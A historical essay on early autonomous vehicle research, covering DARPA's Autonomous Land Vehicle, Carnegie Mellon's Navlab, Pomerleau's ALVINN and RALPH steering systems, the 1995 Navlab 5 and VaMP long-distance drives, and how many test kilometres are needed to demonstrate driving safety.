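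Joining the parts also caused faults that none of them had alone. By November 1985 the vehicle was running 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code on ten processors. Early in 1986 the engineers added a mechanism to turn the camera as the road curved, and the vehicle began to veer from side to side until it left the road. They soon corrected the software, but then the 40-pound camera stripped the mechanism's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly, and they had to remove the mechanism.

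### Where vision ends and reasoning begins

Engineers disagreed about where to divide perception from reasoning. If a dark band crossed the road, for example, the vision program might classify it as something other than road, while the map showed that the road continued. A program had to combine the classification with the map to decide that the band was probably a shadow. That program could be part of the vision system, which would then need the map, or part of the reasoning system, which would then need the details of the picture.

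The choice also determined which organisation got the work. Roland and Shiman report that Hughes and Advanced Decision Systems, the companies responsible for most of the reasoning software, wanted larger roles and the business that came with them. Advanced Decision Systems proposed that its reasoning system control the whole vehicle and hold all the stored knowledge, leaving the vision system to do little more than process images. Researchers at the University of Maryland, who supplied the first vision programs, were mostly interested in problems such as recognising a junction and did not object much.

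Charles Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon objected. His group built complete robots, and he argued for several modules that would each make some decisions, with none in charge of the rest. Martin Marietta eventually chose a more balanced design and replaced the word "vision" with "perception", which suggested more than passive seeing. Roland and Shiman regard the argument as a healthy way to settle a technical question, and it does not seem to have delayed the project much.

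### Navlab's whiteboard

Carnegie Mellon put its ideas into practice on Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van that was running by early 1986. Its modules exchanged information through a program called CODGER, short for "communication database with geometric reasoning". CODGER was based on the blackboard design of Hearsay-II, a Carnegie Mellon program from the 1970s whose modules shared a common store of information. The Navlab researchers called their version a "whiteboard" because it connected the modules without controlling them. Each module ran continuously. When it needed a scene model or part of a map, it requested the data through the whiteboard and waited until another module supplied it.

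*The CODGER System for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Stentz, 1990) lists what a program connecting a robot's modules had to provide. Modules written in different languages and running on different machines needed a common data format and a way to synchronise their exchanges. A programmer also had to be able to change one module without redesigning the others.

The geometry was particularly difficult because sensors produce data at different times. If a van is travelling at 2 metres per second and its laser scan is 3 seconds newer than its camera picture, the van has moved 6 metres between them. A box 10 metres ahead in the laser scan is therefore 16 metres ahead of where the van was when the camera took its picture. A program that combines the two without correcting for this puts the box in the wrong place, possibly on the wrong side of a bend. CODGER tracked positions so that all modules agreed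 on where the van and the objects around it were.

*Vision and navigation for the Carnegie-Mellon Navlab* (1988) reports that the van could drive continuously outdoors, using colour vision to follow the road and three-dimensional vision to avoid obstacles. It moved at only 10 centimetres per second in early tests. But the researchers had no public speed targets to meet, and they could ride in the van and change the software themselves.

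### Reacting first and planning second

A vehicle crossing open country cannot follow a planned path exactly, because its map does not show every bush and rock. If it has to rebuild its model of the scene and replan before responding to each obstacle, it may respond too late. Some researchers therefore proposed reactive control, in which simple programs link sensor readings directly to actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to avoid explicit plans altogether and produce sensible behaviour from many such programs running at once.

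Hughes used a hybrid of the two approaches for the vehicle's cross-country tests in August and December 1987. *Planning and reasoning for autonomous vehicle control* describes a hierarchy in which the lowest modules handled the most urgent tasks and the higher ones handled those that required combining more information. The planner reduced its map route to a series of intermediate goals, and the reactive programs steered towards the next goal when obstacles left more than one direction open.

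Payton's *Exploiting Map Plans as Resources for Action* describes a test that exposed a weakness in this arrangement. The vehicle had to reach a destination without losing radio contact. The map showed that a rock outcrop would block the signal on one side, so the planner placed Goal 2 to take the vehicle around the other. But local obstacles kept the vehicle from turning towards Goal 2, and it passed the rock on the wrong side. Radio contact held after all, so the vehicle could have continued straight to Goal 3. Because the steering programs had received only the location of Goal 2 and not the reason for it, the vehicle kept trying to reach it even though this no longer served any purpose.

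Payton proposed giving them the whole result of the route calculation. A route planner divides the map into cells and gives each one a penalty, which is higher for undesirable places. It then calculates the lowest total penalty for reaching the destination from each cell. Planners usually kept only the best route and discarded the other numbers, although these show which way to go from anywhere on the map.

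In the following invented example, the penalty for entering a cell is 1, or 4 if the cell has no radio contact. The two lower cells on the left have no radio contact. The vehicle starts in the middle of the bottom row and can move up, down or sideways.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (destination) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Rock | 3 |
| 5 | 5 (start) | 4 |

From the starting cell, the neighbouring cell with the lowest number is on the right, so the vehicle should go around the rock on that side. If an obstacle forces it to the left instead, the neighbour with the lowest number is now the cell above it, numbered 1. The vehicle should continue up the left side to the destination, since it has no Goal 2 to turn back for.

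Payton compared these numbers to a "phantom compass". They influenced the steering without controlling it, so the vehicle could still swerve around a bush that was missing from the map. The numbers could not correct larger errors in the map, such as errors about where radio contact would fail, though a separate sensor for signal strength could help in that case.

### How the project ended

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last road demonstration, DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He argued that the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to get the vehicle through the next demonstration, when it should have been integrating new research. Carnegie Mellon had its own vehicle and stood to gain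 from a change of direction, but there was good evidence for the criticism.

DARPA had kept adding demonstrations, including a yearly preview of the next one. In the two months before one of them, the company ran more than 400 tests, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. It avoided risky software and developed methods that suited the test track. An obstacle-avoidance program from Advanced Decision Systems worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park.

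Outside researchers had other difficulties. Most of them used the Unix operating system, which Martin Marietta's computers did not run at first. The company was also not connected to the ARPANET, the network researchers used to share programs, until late 1987 at the earliest. Many research contracts had started too late to help. Carnegie Mellon received its contract in January 1985, and MIT in August, three months after the first demonstration. Three others signed only in 1986.

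After the review, DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed. Few wanted to use it, and many of those interested mainly wanted its sensor images to take back to their laboratories. The first phase had cost over $13 million. Keeping the vehicle available would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year, plus about $2 million for related research. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon had offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million.

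The army would not rescue the project. It had shown interest in robotic vehicles earlier in the decade, and Leighty and Lane described plans to use DARPA's results in army demonstrations. But the army had no formal requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and had given the project little support. One officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target, overlooking that it was only a test bed. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, and Martin Marietta stopped work that winter.

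### The case for the programme

Others judge the project more favourably. The survey *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) credits it as the first project to combine laser ranging, computer vision and automated control. At a 25th-anniversary event reported by FlightGlobal (2010), Kelly said it was the first to use a laser scanner for autonomous navigation and the first to use high-performance parallel computing. Kelly added that almost everything in later autonomous vehicles had originated there.

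That last claim is too broad. The Munich group developed its methods independently and without a laser, and its van already had about a dozen processors in 1987. Kelly was also speaking at a celebration held by Lockheed Martin, the successor to the company that built the vehicle. The narrower claim about combining sensors is more convincing, because the vehicle used a camera and a laser scanner on the same road.

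The Good Science Project, which studies how research agencies work, argues that the vehicle should be judged mainly by its effect on research. Strategic Computing raised DARPA's yearly budget for computer vision from $2–3 million to $8–9 million and paid for Navlab, which continued for years after the Denver vehicle was gone. Roland and Shiman also see Navlab as a continuation of the project, but conclude that the original vehicle "stifled" new technology instead of advancing it. Both judgements can be right if the wider programme deserves most of the credit. Carnegie Mellon built Navlab partly because researchers could not get enough use out of the Denver vehicle.

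### What better management could have changed

DARPA could have avoided several of the problems by signing the research contracts before setting the demonstration dates, requiring compatible computers, and giving researchers their own vehicle from the start. It could also have involved the army earlier, as it did in the 1990s with Demo II. People on the project disagreed about its aim too. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro (2008) recalls writing a route-planning program when two managers came in. One wanted it to be "more AI-like" and the other wanted "a more engineering approach". DARPA was having the same argument and settled it in favour of engineering.

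Some of these problems were easing when the project ended. Martin Marietta sent an employee to study under Thorpe, and from the summer of 1986 Carnegie Mellon supplied software for path planning, obstacle detection and sensor calibration. In 1987 the vehicle got computers that ran Unix. With another year or two, researchers might have made much better use of the vehicle.

Integration would still have been difficult. DARPA assigned Carnegie Mellon to combine other laboratories' vision programs into one system and did not hold it to Martin Marietta's demonstration schedule. The group concluded that its own software worked better, because programs written elsewhere were hard to integrate and often failed outside the laboratory. DARPA considered making cooperation a condition of further funding but decided against it. Firmer management could have enforced common formats, but it could not have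 made programs developed only on laboratory pictures work outdoors.

Perception was the hardest limit to work around. The National Research Council gave a figure of about 100 MIPS for the vehicle in 1989, 100 to 1,000 times less than DARPA had estimated the vision system would need. Carnegie Mellon's experience also suggests the deadlines were not the main cause. Its researchers worked under much less pressure and kept going after the cancellation, yet in 1991 they found that no single perception system could handle every kind of road.

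## Learning to steer from examples

Carnegie Mellon's researchers had written separate programs for marked roads, dirt roads and changing light. Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, looked for a way to avoid writing such programs. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), learned from examples which way to steer for a given picture of the road.

### The first network

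In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described the first version of the network, which had three layers of units. The input layer held 1,217 numbers: 960 from a camera picture shrunk to 30 rows and 32 columns, 256 from a laser image of 8 by 32 points, and one that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture. Each of the 29 units in the middle, or hidden, layer multiplied every input by a connection strength and added up the results. The output layer combined the hidden units in the same way. It had 45 units for steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and one for the road's relative brightness. The van steered in the direction of the most active steering unit.

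Pomerleau set the connection strengths by back-propagation. After each example, the training program compared the network's outputs with the correct ones and changed every connection slightly to reduce the error. The correct outputs formed a "hill", with a value of 1 at the correct steering direction and smaller values on either side. Slightly different pictures therefore needed only slightly different outputs, which made the task easier to learn.

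The network first trained on 1,200 computer-drawn roads. It then drove Navlab along a 400-metre path through woods at 0.5 metres per second. The university's best hand-written program drove the same path about as accurately at twice that speed, but it ran on the Warp parallel computer, while the network ran on an ordinary workstation. The network trained for half an hour, whereas the hand-written program took many months to develop and tune.

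Training on drawings still required handwork. Pomerleau reports in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), that the drawing program had nearly 200 settings for things like shadows and road width. When the drawn bends were gentler than the real ones, the network failed on sharp bends. Drawing motorways or open country would have required a much more complicated program.

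### Learning from a human driver

Pomerleau next trained the network while a person drove, using the camera image as the input and the position of the steering wheel as the correct answer. The version he described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* used only the camera and had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs. It learned to steer on a road in about five minutes.

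A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the examples never showed how to get back there after an error. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose. But swerving in traffic was dangerous, and someone would have had to switch off the learning each time the van swerved away from the centre, or the network would have learned to swerve too.

Instead, he altered the pictures. From each one, the program made 14 copies that showed the road as it would look if the van were farther to one side or pointing in a slightly different direction. It then calculated how a driver in that position should steer. The calculation aimed for the point that the real driver would reach in two to three seconds:

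miss = cos(angle) × (driver's curve + shift + distance ahead × tan(angle))

turning radius = (distance ahead² + miss²) ÷ (2 × miss)

Here the miss is how far to one side of that point the van would pass if it drove straight on. The driver's curve is how far sideways the driver's own steering would take the van, which is zero on a straight course.

Suppose the driver is going straight at 30 km/h, so the point is 20 metres ahead, and the program makes a copy in which the van is 0.5 metres too far to the right. If the shrunken picture has a focal length of 40 pixels, road markings 5 metres away move 40 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 4 pixels to the left, and those 20 metres away move 1 pixel. The miss is 0.5 metres, so the correct steering is a left turn with a radius of (20² + 0.5²) ÷ (2 × 0.5), or about 400 metres. If the 30 outputs are evenly spaced between left and right turns of 30 metres' radius, the hill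 moves about one unit to the left. If the copy also points the van 2 degrees to the right, the miss grows to 1.2 metres, the radius shrinks to about 170 metres, and the hill moves between two and three units to the left.

Shifting a picture also leaves a gap at one side, where the camera had not recorded the ground. Pomerleau first filled each missing pixel with the nearest visible piece of ground, which smeared the white line at the edge of the road sideways. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear and drove badly on real pictures, which had none. He then filled the gap by extending the lines along the direction of travel. On 100 test pictures, this reduced the average error from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

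A second problem was that the network forgot. After a long straight stretch, it would lose what it had learned about bends. The program therefore kept a store of 200 examples and chose which ones to discard so that left and right turns stayed in balance. Pomerleau tested three networks on 100 metres of path, after training that had ended in a long right-hand bend:

| Training examples | Average position | Standard deviation |
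|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures only | Drove off the right side | – |
| With altered copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| With altered copies and the store | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

### Roads and speeds

The same method worked on very different roads, and with a laser sensor that recorded reflected light it also worked in the dark.

| Road | Top speed |
|---|---|
| Paved path 2.9 metres wide, in a van 2.55 metres wide | 16 km/h |
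| The same path in reverse | 16 km/h |
| The same path at night, using the laser | 10 km/h |
| Suburban street without markings | 21 km/h |
| Multi-lane highway | 89 km/h |

On a dirt road, ALVINN followed two wheel ruts with grass between them. Grass both on and off the road could confuse a program like SCARF, which looked for one road-coloured region. In reverse, ALVINN did better than its human trainer, who could keep the van centred only up to 11 km/h.

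The highway runs used Navlab II, a converted army vehicle. The longest run covered 34 kilometres of an old highway in ordinary traffic at an average of 72 km/h, and 14 cars overtook the vehicle. The run ended when the road changed width and the safety driver had to take over.

According to Pomerleau, ALVINN used the same computers as the hand-written programs but drove the university's vehicles four to six times faster than those programs did on the roads they were designed for. The network needed only about 5,000 multiplications per picture and could process 25 pictures per second. Thorpe and Kanade (1991) report in *Second Annual Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation* that SCARF had needed about 4 seconds per picture on a similar workstation, although a simplified version cut this to half a second. At 32 km/h, the van moves about 36 centimetres between pictures with ALVINN and 4.4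 metres with the simplified SCARF.

The National Research Council credits ALVINN with raising road speeds from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h by 1991. The lower speed was the Autonomous Land Vehicle's and the higher one was Navlab II's, so part of the gain came from a faster vehicle. Dickmanns's van had also reached 96 km/h in 1987 with hand-written edge detectors, though on an empty new motorway. ALVINN's clearer advantage was that it could learn to drive on a range of roads, taking a few minutes to learn each one.

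### What the network had learned

Each network worked only on the kind of road it had trained on. One trained on a single-lane path could not drive on a two-lane street. Snow made the path darker than its surroundings instead of lighter, so a network trained in one condition failed in the other. Pomerleau acknowledged that a hand-written program had an advantage when a road was the same except twice as wide, because a programmer could just change where the program looked.

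Pomerleau disputed that a network's workings were hidden. He drew the connection strengths as pictures, which showed, for example, that one hidden unit responded to a road-shaped area on the left and favoured a left turn. But such analysis often came too late. One network learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on its right. When the van turned round, it swerved from one edge of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that some had learned to detect the ditch, which was now on the left. The programmer of a hand-written system would at least have known before the test which features it used.

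Cars in the next lane and barriers on bridges caused similar trouble, because a training run of less than 3 kilometres might not include any. Pomerleau added artificial objects near the edges of the training pictures so the network would learn to ignore them. This helped with passing cars, but not with a car straight ahead that hid the lane markings.

The network also had no information about the route. At a fork, its output could have two hills, one for each road. Which hill was stronger might change from picture to picture, and the van would swing between the roads until it drove off both.

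### Rules and a map to choose among networks

Pomerleau and his colleagues added a map and a set of rules to handle junctions and changes of road. They first drove the route to record the roads, while a laser scanner recorded landmarks such as mailboxes. A person then drew trigger lines across the roads on the map. When the van crossed one, the map program sent a message, for example that a two-lane road was starting.

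A rule-based program called the arbitrator used these messages to decide which source should steer:

- On a two-lane road, follow the two-lane network.
- At a junction, follow the direction from the map.
- If the obstacle network calls for a sharp turn, follow that instead.

The third rule worked because the obstacle network, which trained on laser images, steered straight ahead when the way was clear. Thorpe and Kanade's report describes a half-mile (800-metre) run through a suburb, in which the van passed through three junctions, steered around parked cars and stopped one metre from its destination.

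The rules were simple because the map supplied the facts they needed. The van did not have to recognise a junction if it knew its own position. But its motion sensors built up an error of about 1 percent of the distance travelled, or 8 metres over this route, so it had to correct its position from the landmarks. The method suited a vehicle that drove the same route repeatedly, such as a rural mail van. The system could not follow an instruction like "turn left on Seneca Road", because no network could read the sign.

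### Estimating a network's confidence

A network always produced a steering direction, even for a road unlike any in its training. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau described a way to detect such cases without a map. He added 960 outputs and trained the network to reproduce its own input picture as well as to steer. With so few hidden units, it could reproduce only the kinds of picture it had trained on. The program measured the match by the correlation between the two pictures:

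correlation = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) ÷ (spread of I × spread of R)

I stands for the pixels of the input, R for those of the reproduction, and the spread is the standard deviation.

If one row of a picture shows a single-lane road as 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the network reproduces it exactly, the correlation between the two rows is 1. If the van then reaches a wider road that appears as 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and the network still produces the narrow road's row, the correlation falls to (0.333 − 0.667 × 0.333) ÷ (0.471 × 0.471) = 0.5.

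On a quarter-mile stretch that changed from one lane to two, the mismatch between the pictures rose and fell with the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. The van ran several networks at once and followed the one with the best match, driving on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 48 km/h. If every network matched badly, the program could detect that none suited the road. But a good match showed only that the picture was familiar. Pomerleau had not yet tested the method outside driving, and one short stretch of road is limited evidence even for driving.

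### RALPH

Choosing among networks helped only if one of them already suited the road. Retraining took about two minutes, enough time for a car at 89 km/h to travel 3 kilometres. In *System and method for estimating lateral position*, a patent filed in 1995, Pomerleau (1997) gave this delay as a reason for a new method, which he called RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler).

RALPH, which had no neural network, first converted the part of the picture showing the road ahead into an overhead view of 30 rows and 32 columns, with every row covering the same width of ground. In this view, lane markings, ruts and oil stains ran straight up the picture on a straight road and curved on a bend.

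To measure the bend, the program tried nine curvatures: the best one from the previous picture and four on either side of it. For each, it slid every row sideways to straighten a bend of that curvature, using roughly the offset that the Munich group's formula gives for a constant radius. It then added up the brightness in each column. If the curvature was right, the markings lined up and the totals changed abruptly from one column to the next. The program scored each curvature by adding the five largest changes between neighbouring columns, and chose the one with the highest score.

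Suppose a picture has three rows and six columns, and a white line appears in column 2 of the nearest row, column 3 of the middle row and column 5 of the farthest row.

| Curvature tried | Shifts to the left | Column totals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Correct bend | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6 |

The program also used the winning column totals to find the car's position in the lane. It compared them with a template, a set of totals recorded when the car was centred, and slid one along the other until they matched best. The distance it slid them was the car's distance from the centre.

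The template was the only part that depended on the particular road, and the program kept updating it. If the road surface changed suddenly, RALPH could switch to a stored template or build one from the top rows of the picture, which showed the new surface before the car reached it. RALPH assumed that useful features ran parallel to the road, but it didn't need to identify them. On a road without such features, the score was low, which served as a warning.

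Pomerleau and Jochem (1996) report in *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* that the RALPH vision system performed well in extensive tests, including Navlab 5's 1995 drive across America. RALPH could steer the car or warn a human driver. In *RALPH*, Pomerleau (1995) emphasises crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road, which killed nearly 15,000 people a year in the United States.

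### Why learning stopped at steering

Pomerleau had replaced his network with a hand-written method for steering, the task the network did best. ALVINN was limited by having very little data and computing power, and by a training method that suited steering much better than the rest of driving. Learning from examples was not itself the obstacle, since today's learned driving systems do far more than steer.

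A four-minute training session used only about 100 camera pictures, plus altered copies of them. If a box lies in the road once every 10,000 kilometres, a 3-kilometre training run has a 0.03 percent chance of including one. The copies could show the same road from a new position, but not an object the camera had never recorded.

Pomerleau tried networks with up to 70 hidden units and up to two hidden layers for steering on one kind of road, and none did significantly better than a network with four hidden units. He trained one network to drive both with and without snow, but he had to collect pictures in both conditions first and could no longer train it during a single drive. He judged that training one network for a wide variety of situations would be extremely difficult, so he used several.

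The small picture also made much of the driving task impossible. At a focal length of 40 pixels, a pixel covers a width of one metre at a distance of 40 metres, so a child that far away would fill less than half a pixel. A 512 by 480 picture would show the child clearly, but it has 256 times as many pixels. If training time grew in proportion, four minutes of training would become about 17 hours, even without extra hidden units to recognise children.

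More computing power would not have settled what the network should copy. When the task is steering, the driver's steering shows the correct answer for every picture, and that answer depends mostly on where the road is. But a driver may wait at a junction because of a sign that has already passed out of view, or a car far off to one side. Pomerleau's thesis describes a network, developed at the company TRW, that learned from people to change lanes and avoid other cars in a simulated driving game. It received the positions of the other cars directly, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. It also copied its trainers' habits, and tended to cut off other cars after lessons from an aggressive driver.

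Pomerleau rejected trial-and-error learning for outdoor driving, although it needed no human driver to copy, because a single mistake could wreck the vehicle. He planned to add separate modules for traffic lights and street signs, and a camera mount that could turn towards them. The nearest practical use he foresaw on ordinary roads was a "super cruise control", in which a person would drive briefly to train the network and then let it take over steering and speed.

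## Judging whether a car drove well enough

In 1995 two research cars made long journeys on public roads. Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States in July. In November, Dickmanns's group took VaMP, one of the Mercedes saloons from the 1994 Paris demonstrations, from Munich to Odense, Denmark, and back. Carnegie Mellon's team reported that Navlab 5 had steered itself for about 98 percent of the way, and Dickmanns's group reported that VaMP had driven itself for about 95 percent. These figures measure different things, and neither shows how close the cars were to driving without a person.

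### Navlab 5 crosses America

Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem drove Navlab 5 from Pittsburgh to San Diego in nine days. Pomerleau's program, RALPH, steered by following the visible lines and streaks on the road. The two men operated the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so RALPH never had to slow down for a lorry or stop for an obstacle.

Automotive IQ's *Top Five* reports that the car steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent, leaving 52 miles of manual steering. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) lists new road surfaces without lane markings, a low sun, and shadows as the main reasons for taking the wheel. Pomerleau and Jochem had developed RALPH only a few months earlier and were fairly confident that it would work more than 90 percent of the time. They also wanted data from unfamiliar roads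 to improve the program, so the trip was an experiment as well as a demonstration.

### VaMP drives to Denmark

VaMP steered, controlled its speed and slowed down behind other vehicles. The safety driver set the desired speed and decided when to change lanes. When the driver switched on the indicator, the car changed lanes by itself, which it did more than 400 times. In Paris the car had monitored traffic behind it, but the version with new processors used only the forward cameras, so the driver had to check that the next lane was clear.

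Dickmanns reports more than 1,600 kilometres of automatic driving, about 95 percent of the distance attempted. *1995*, a web page on the history of robot cars, gives the figure as 1,678 kilometres, which implies that about 1,770 kilometres were attempted. The longest stretch without intervention was 158 kilometres.

VaMP usually drove at 80 to 130 km/h but came close to 180 km/h on a quiet stretch in northern Germany. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the safety driver was responsible for spotting distant obstacles at that speed. Even braking firmly at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 208 metres to stop from 180 km/h, and in 1994 the system had tracked vehicles only up to about 100 metres away. After the trip, the group set a target of 250 to 300 metres for its next system.

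Construction sites caused many of the interruptions. German road crews mark temporary lanes in yellow and leave the old white lines in place. VaMP's cameras were black-and-white, so the program could not distinguish the temporary lines from the old ones, and it failed. On ordinary stretches it could often restart itself after losing the road, but at a construction site it would fail again, so the driver had to take over until the site ended.

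| | Navlab 5 | VaMP |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Automatic | Automatic |
| Throttle and brake | Human | Automatic, at a speed set by the driver |
| Automated distance | 4,501 km | 1,678 km |
| Automated share | 98 percent | About 95 percent |
| Reported causes of takeovers | Missing markings, low sun, shadows | Mainly construction sites |

### What a percentage leaves out

The automated share depends on how often a person takes over and for how long:

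automated share = average automatic stretch ÷ (average automatic stretch + average manual stretch)

If a car drives itself for 95 percent of the distance and a person drives 1 kilometre at each takeover, there is one takeover for every 19 kilometres of automatic driving. If the person drives 10 kilometres each time, there is one for every 190 kilometres. For Navlab 5's 98.2 percent, the distances are about 54 and 540 kilometres. The percentages therefore can't show which car needed help more often. Navlab 5 also automated only the steering, which makes the percentages even harder to compare.

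VaMP's published statistics do put an upper limit on the average length of its automatic stretches. Five stretches were longer than 100 kilometres, and the longest was 158 kilometres. If all five had been that long, they would have covered 790 of the 1,678 automatic kilometres. The other 888 kilometres would have required at least nine stretches of 100 kilometres or less. That makes at least 14 stretches, averaging no more than 120 kilometres. The true average was probably much lower, because Dickmanns describes many short stretches with frequent interruptions.

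The car's best results also had little to do with its interruptions. VaMP rarely strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre of its lane, which Dickmanns considered at least as accurate as a typical human driver. But a car can hold its lane almost perfectly for an hour and then lose the road at a construction site. According to Dyna-Vision, the main lesson of the trip was that the next system should be able to detect its own errors at every stage, from finding edges to choosing a manoeuvre.

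### Why an intervention is not a crash

The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an official review, gives a rate of one death per 100 million kilometres for human drivers in the United States. At one interruption per 120 kilometres, VaMP would have had about 830,000 interruptions over that distance.

Most of VaMP's interruptions would not have led to a death, so the car was not 830,000 times more dangerous than a human driver. Some might not have led to an accident. In one case the driver took over at around 180 km/h, and Dickmanns suggests that he may not have trusted the car to see far enough ahead. Other automatic stretches may have ended because the car needed fuel. But without a safety driver, VaMP could have matched the human death rate only if no more than one interruption in 830,000 had ended in a death. Nobody knew the real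 fraction, because the safety driver's job was to take over before an accident could happen.

Counting interventions can also make a car look better than it is. A driver who checks the next lane before every lane change is helping the car, but this doesn't count as taking over, so the 95 percent figure leaves it out. If another vehicle was in the way one time in 20, VaMP would have moved towards one about 20 times in 400 unchecked lane changes.

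The human average is also too easy a standard for a car that stays on motorways. According to the Transportation Research Board, urban Interstates carried nearly 15 percent of American traffic but had 5 percent of the fatal crashes. Their fatal crash rate was therefore about a third of the average, or roughly one per 300 million kilometres.

### How far a car has to drive to prove itself

The most direct way to show that a car is reliable is to drive it a long way without a failure. Suppose a car fails once every N kilometres on average, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through a test of D kilometres without failing is

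P(no failures) = e^(−D/N)

where e is about 2.718. For 95 percent confidence, a car this unreliable should have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

e^(−D/N) = 0.05

D = N × ln 20 ≈ 3N

Showing that a car has fewer than one failure per N kilometres takes about 3N kilometres of driving without a failure. A car would have to drive 300 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show that it matches the average human rate of one death per 100 million kilometres. One car driving day and night at 100 km/h would need 342 years, and a fleet of 100 would need almost three and a half. If one fatal accident occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 4.7N, or 470 million kilometres.

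In the 1970s John McCarthy allowed 25,000 car-years for testing his automatic chauffeur. At 15,000 kilometres per year, that comes to 375 million kilometres. That distance would be enough to show that a car was as safe as the average driver of the 1990s, but not that it was five times safer, which was his goal.

By the same rule, 1,678 kilometres without any failure would have shown only that VaMP failed less than once per 560 kilometres. Engineers could test for less serious failures much faster. A goal of one intervention per 10,000 kilometres, for example, would take 30,000 kilometres without an intervention to confirm. But a major change to the program could introduce new faults, so the team would have to start counting again.

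The rule also assumes that the test resembles the driving the car will do later. At Westrack, a pavement test site in Nevada, driverless trucks followed a buried cable around a 2.9-kilometre oval. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) reports that the trucks covered more than 800,000 kilometres. If they had done so without a failure, this would show fewer than one failure per 267,000 kilometres, but only on that oval. The trucks had two problems that a short test on the same track would have missed. They swung from side to side where the cable was slightly out of place and wore grooves in the road, until the trucks became hard to control and workers had to repave the section. Their weight also dragged the cable along under the flexible asphalt until it snapped.

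The cars had not driven far enough for useful statistics, so people had to rely on judgement. In 1992 Dickmanns's van VaMoRs became, by his account, the first vehicle with permission to drive automatically on all kinds of public roads in normal traffic. The officer responsible for licensing German military vehicles gave the permission after watching the group's progress for six years. He judged the safety crew as well as the car, noting how careful the crew was, and the group had to test with at least two people on board.

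### PROMETHEUS

The large research programmes relied mostly on demonstrations. PROMETHEUS, a European programme that ran from 1987 to 1995, had a budget usually given as €749 million. Only a small part of it concerned cars that drove by camera. *Computer Vision for Support of Road Vehicle Drivers* explains that the programme covered all aspects of road traffic. Dickmanns's group worked in a sub-project called Pro-Art.

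The Paris demonstrations of 1994 were the final test of the PROMETHEUS programme. Dickmanns reports that VaMP and its twin VITA-2 were the only PROMETHEUS vehicles that could drive themselves by machine vision in public traffic on a three-lane road. One success shows that a car can do something, so a demonstration is good evidence of what a car can do but weak evidence of how often it will fail.

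Daimler-Benz and the Munich group drew different conclusions from the results. VaMP's vision system still cost more than the car. Daimler-Benz turned from basic research to products it could sell, and decided to develop simpler driver-assistance systems with cameras fixed to the body of the car. The Munich group wanted a more general system, with cameras that could turn like eyes and programs that could handle junctions, cobblestones and roads without markings. The partners ended their cooperation in 1996, and the Munich group joined American researchers in a defence project on driving along minor roads and across country.

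### The Automated Highway System

In the United States, Congress set the test in advance. In a 1991 transport act, it instructed the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, and to have a fully automated road or test track operating by 1997. The act provided $650 million for research on intelligent transport in general, according to the Transportation Research Board, though the whole sum is sometimes attributed to this project. The department assigned about a tenth of its research money in this field to automated highways, and planned to spend an average of $20 million a year for seven years.

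In 1994 the department gave the work to a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California's PATH programme. It had to stage the demonstration by 1997 and then choose, build and test one system by 2002.

The demonstration took place in August 1997 on 12 kilometres of carpool lanes near San Diego. Concrete barriers separated the lanes from other traffic. PATH ran eight Buicks in a platoon, a close line of cars, with gaps of 6.5 metres. The cars steered by magnets in the road and exchanged data by radio 50 times per second. Carnegie Mellon showed "free agents", cars and buses that used cameras, radar and laser sensors and did not need a special road. One of its cars detected a plastic barrel, steered around it and radioed a warning to the vehicles behind.

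Thorpe and colleagues count 21 automated vehicles and about 12,800 kilometres of automatic driving, including dress rehearsals. Even with no failures over that distance, the 3N rule would show only that failures occurred less than once per 4,300 kilometres. The organisers also arranged the traffic to make lane changes easy, and used simulated traffic to make a car stop instead of swerving. The Transportation Research Board concluded that the organisers had designed the event "more to display, rather than assess" what the vehicles could do.

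A more basic problem was that the programme's main promised benefit, more traffic per lane, depended on keeping ordinary cars out. Suppose cars 5 metres long travel at 100 km/h in platoons of eight, with 6.5 metres between cars and 60 metres between platoons. Each platoon takes up 40 + 45.5 + 60 = 145.5 metres, or about 18 metres per car, so a lane can carry about 5,500 cars an hour. The consortium assumed 2,200 for ordinary driving. In its own models, platoons carried between 2,300 and 11,000, but there was little gain when automated cars shared lanes with human drivers.

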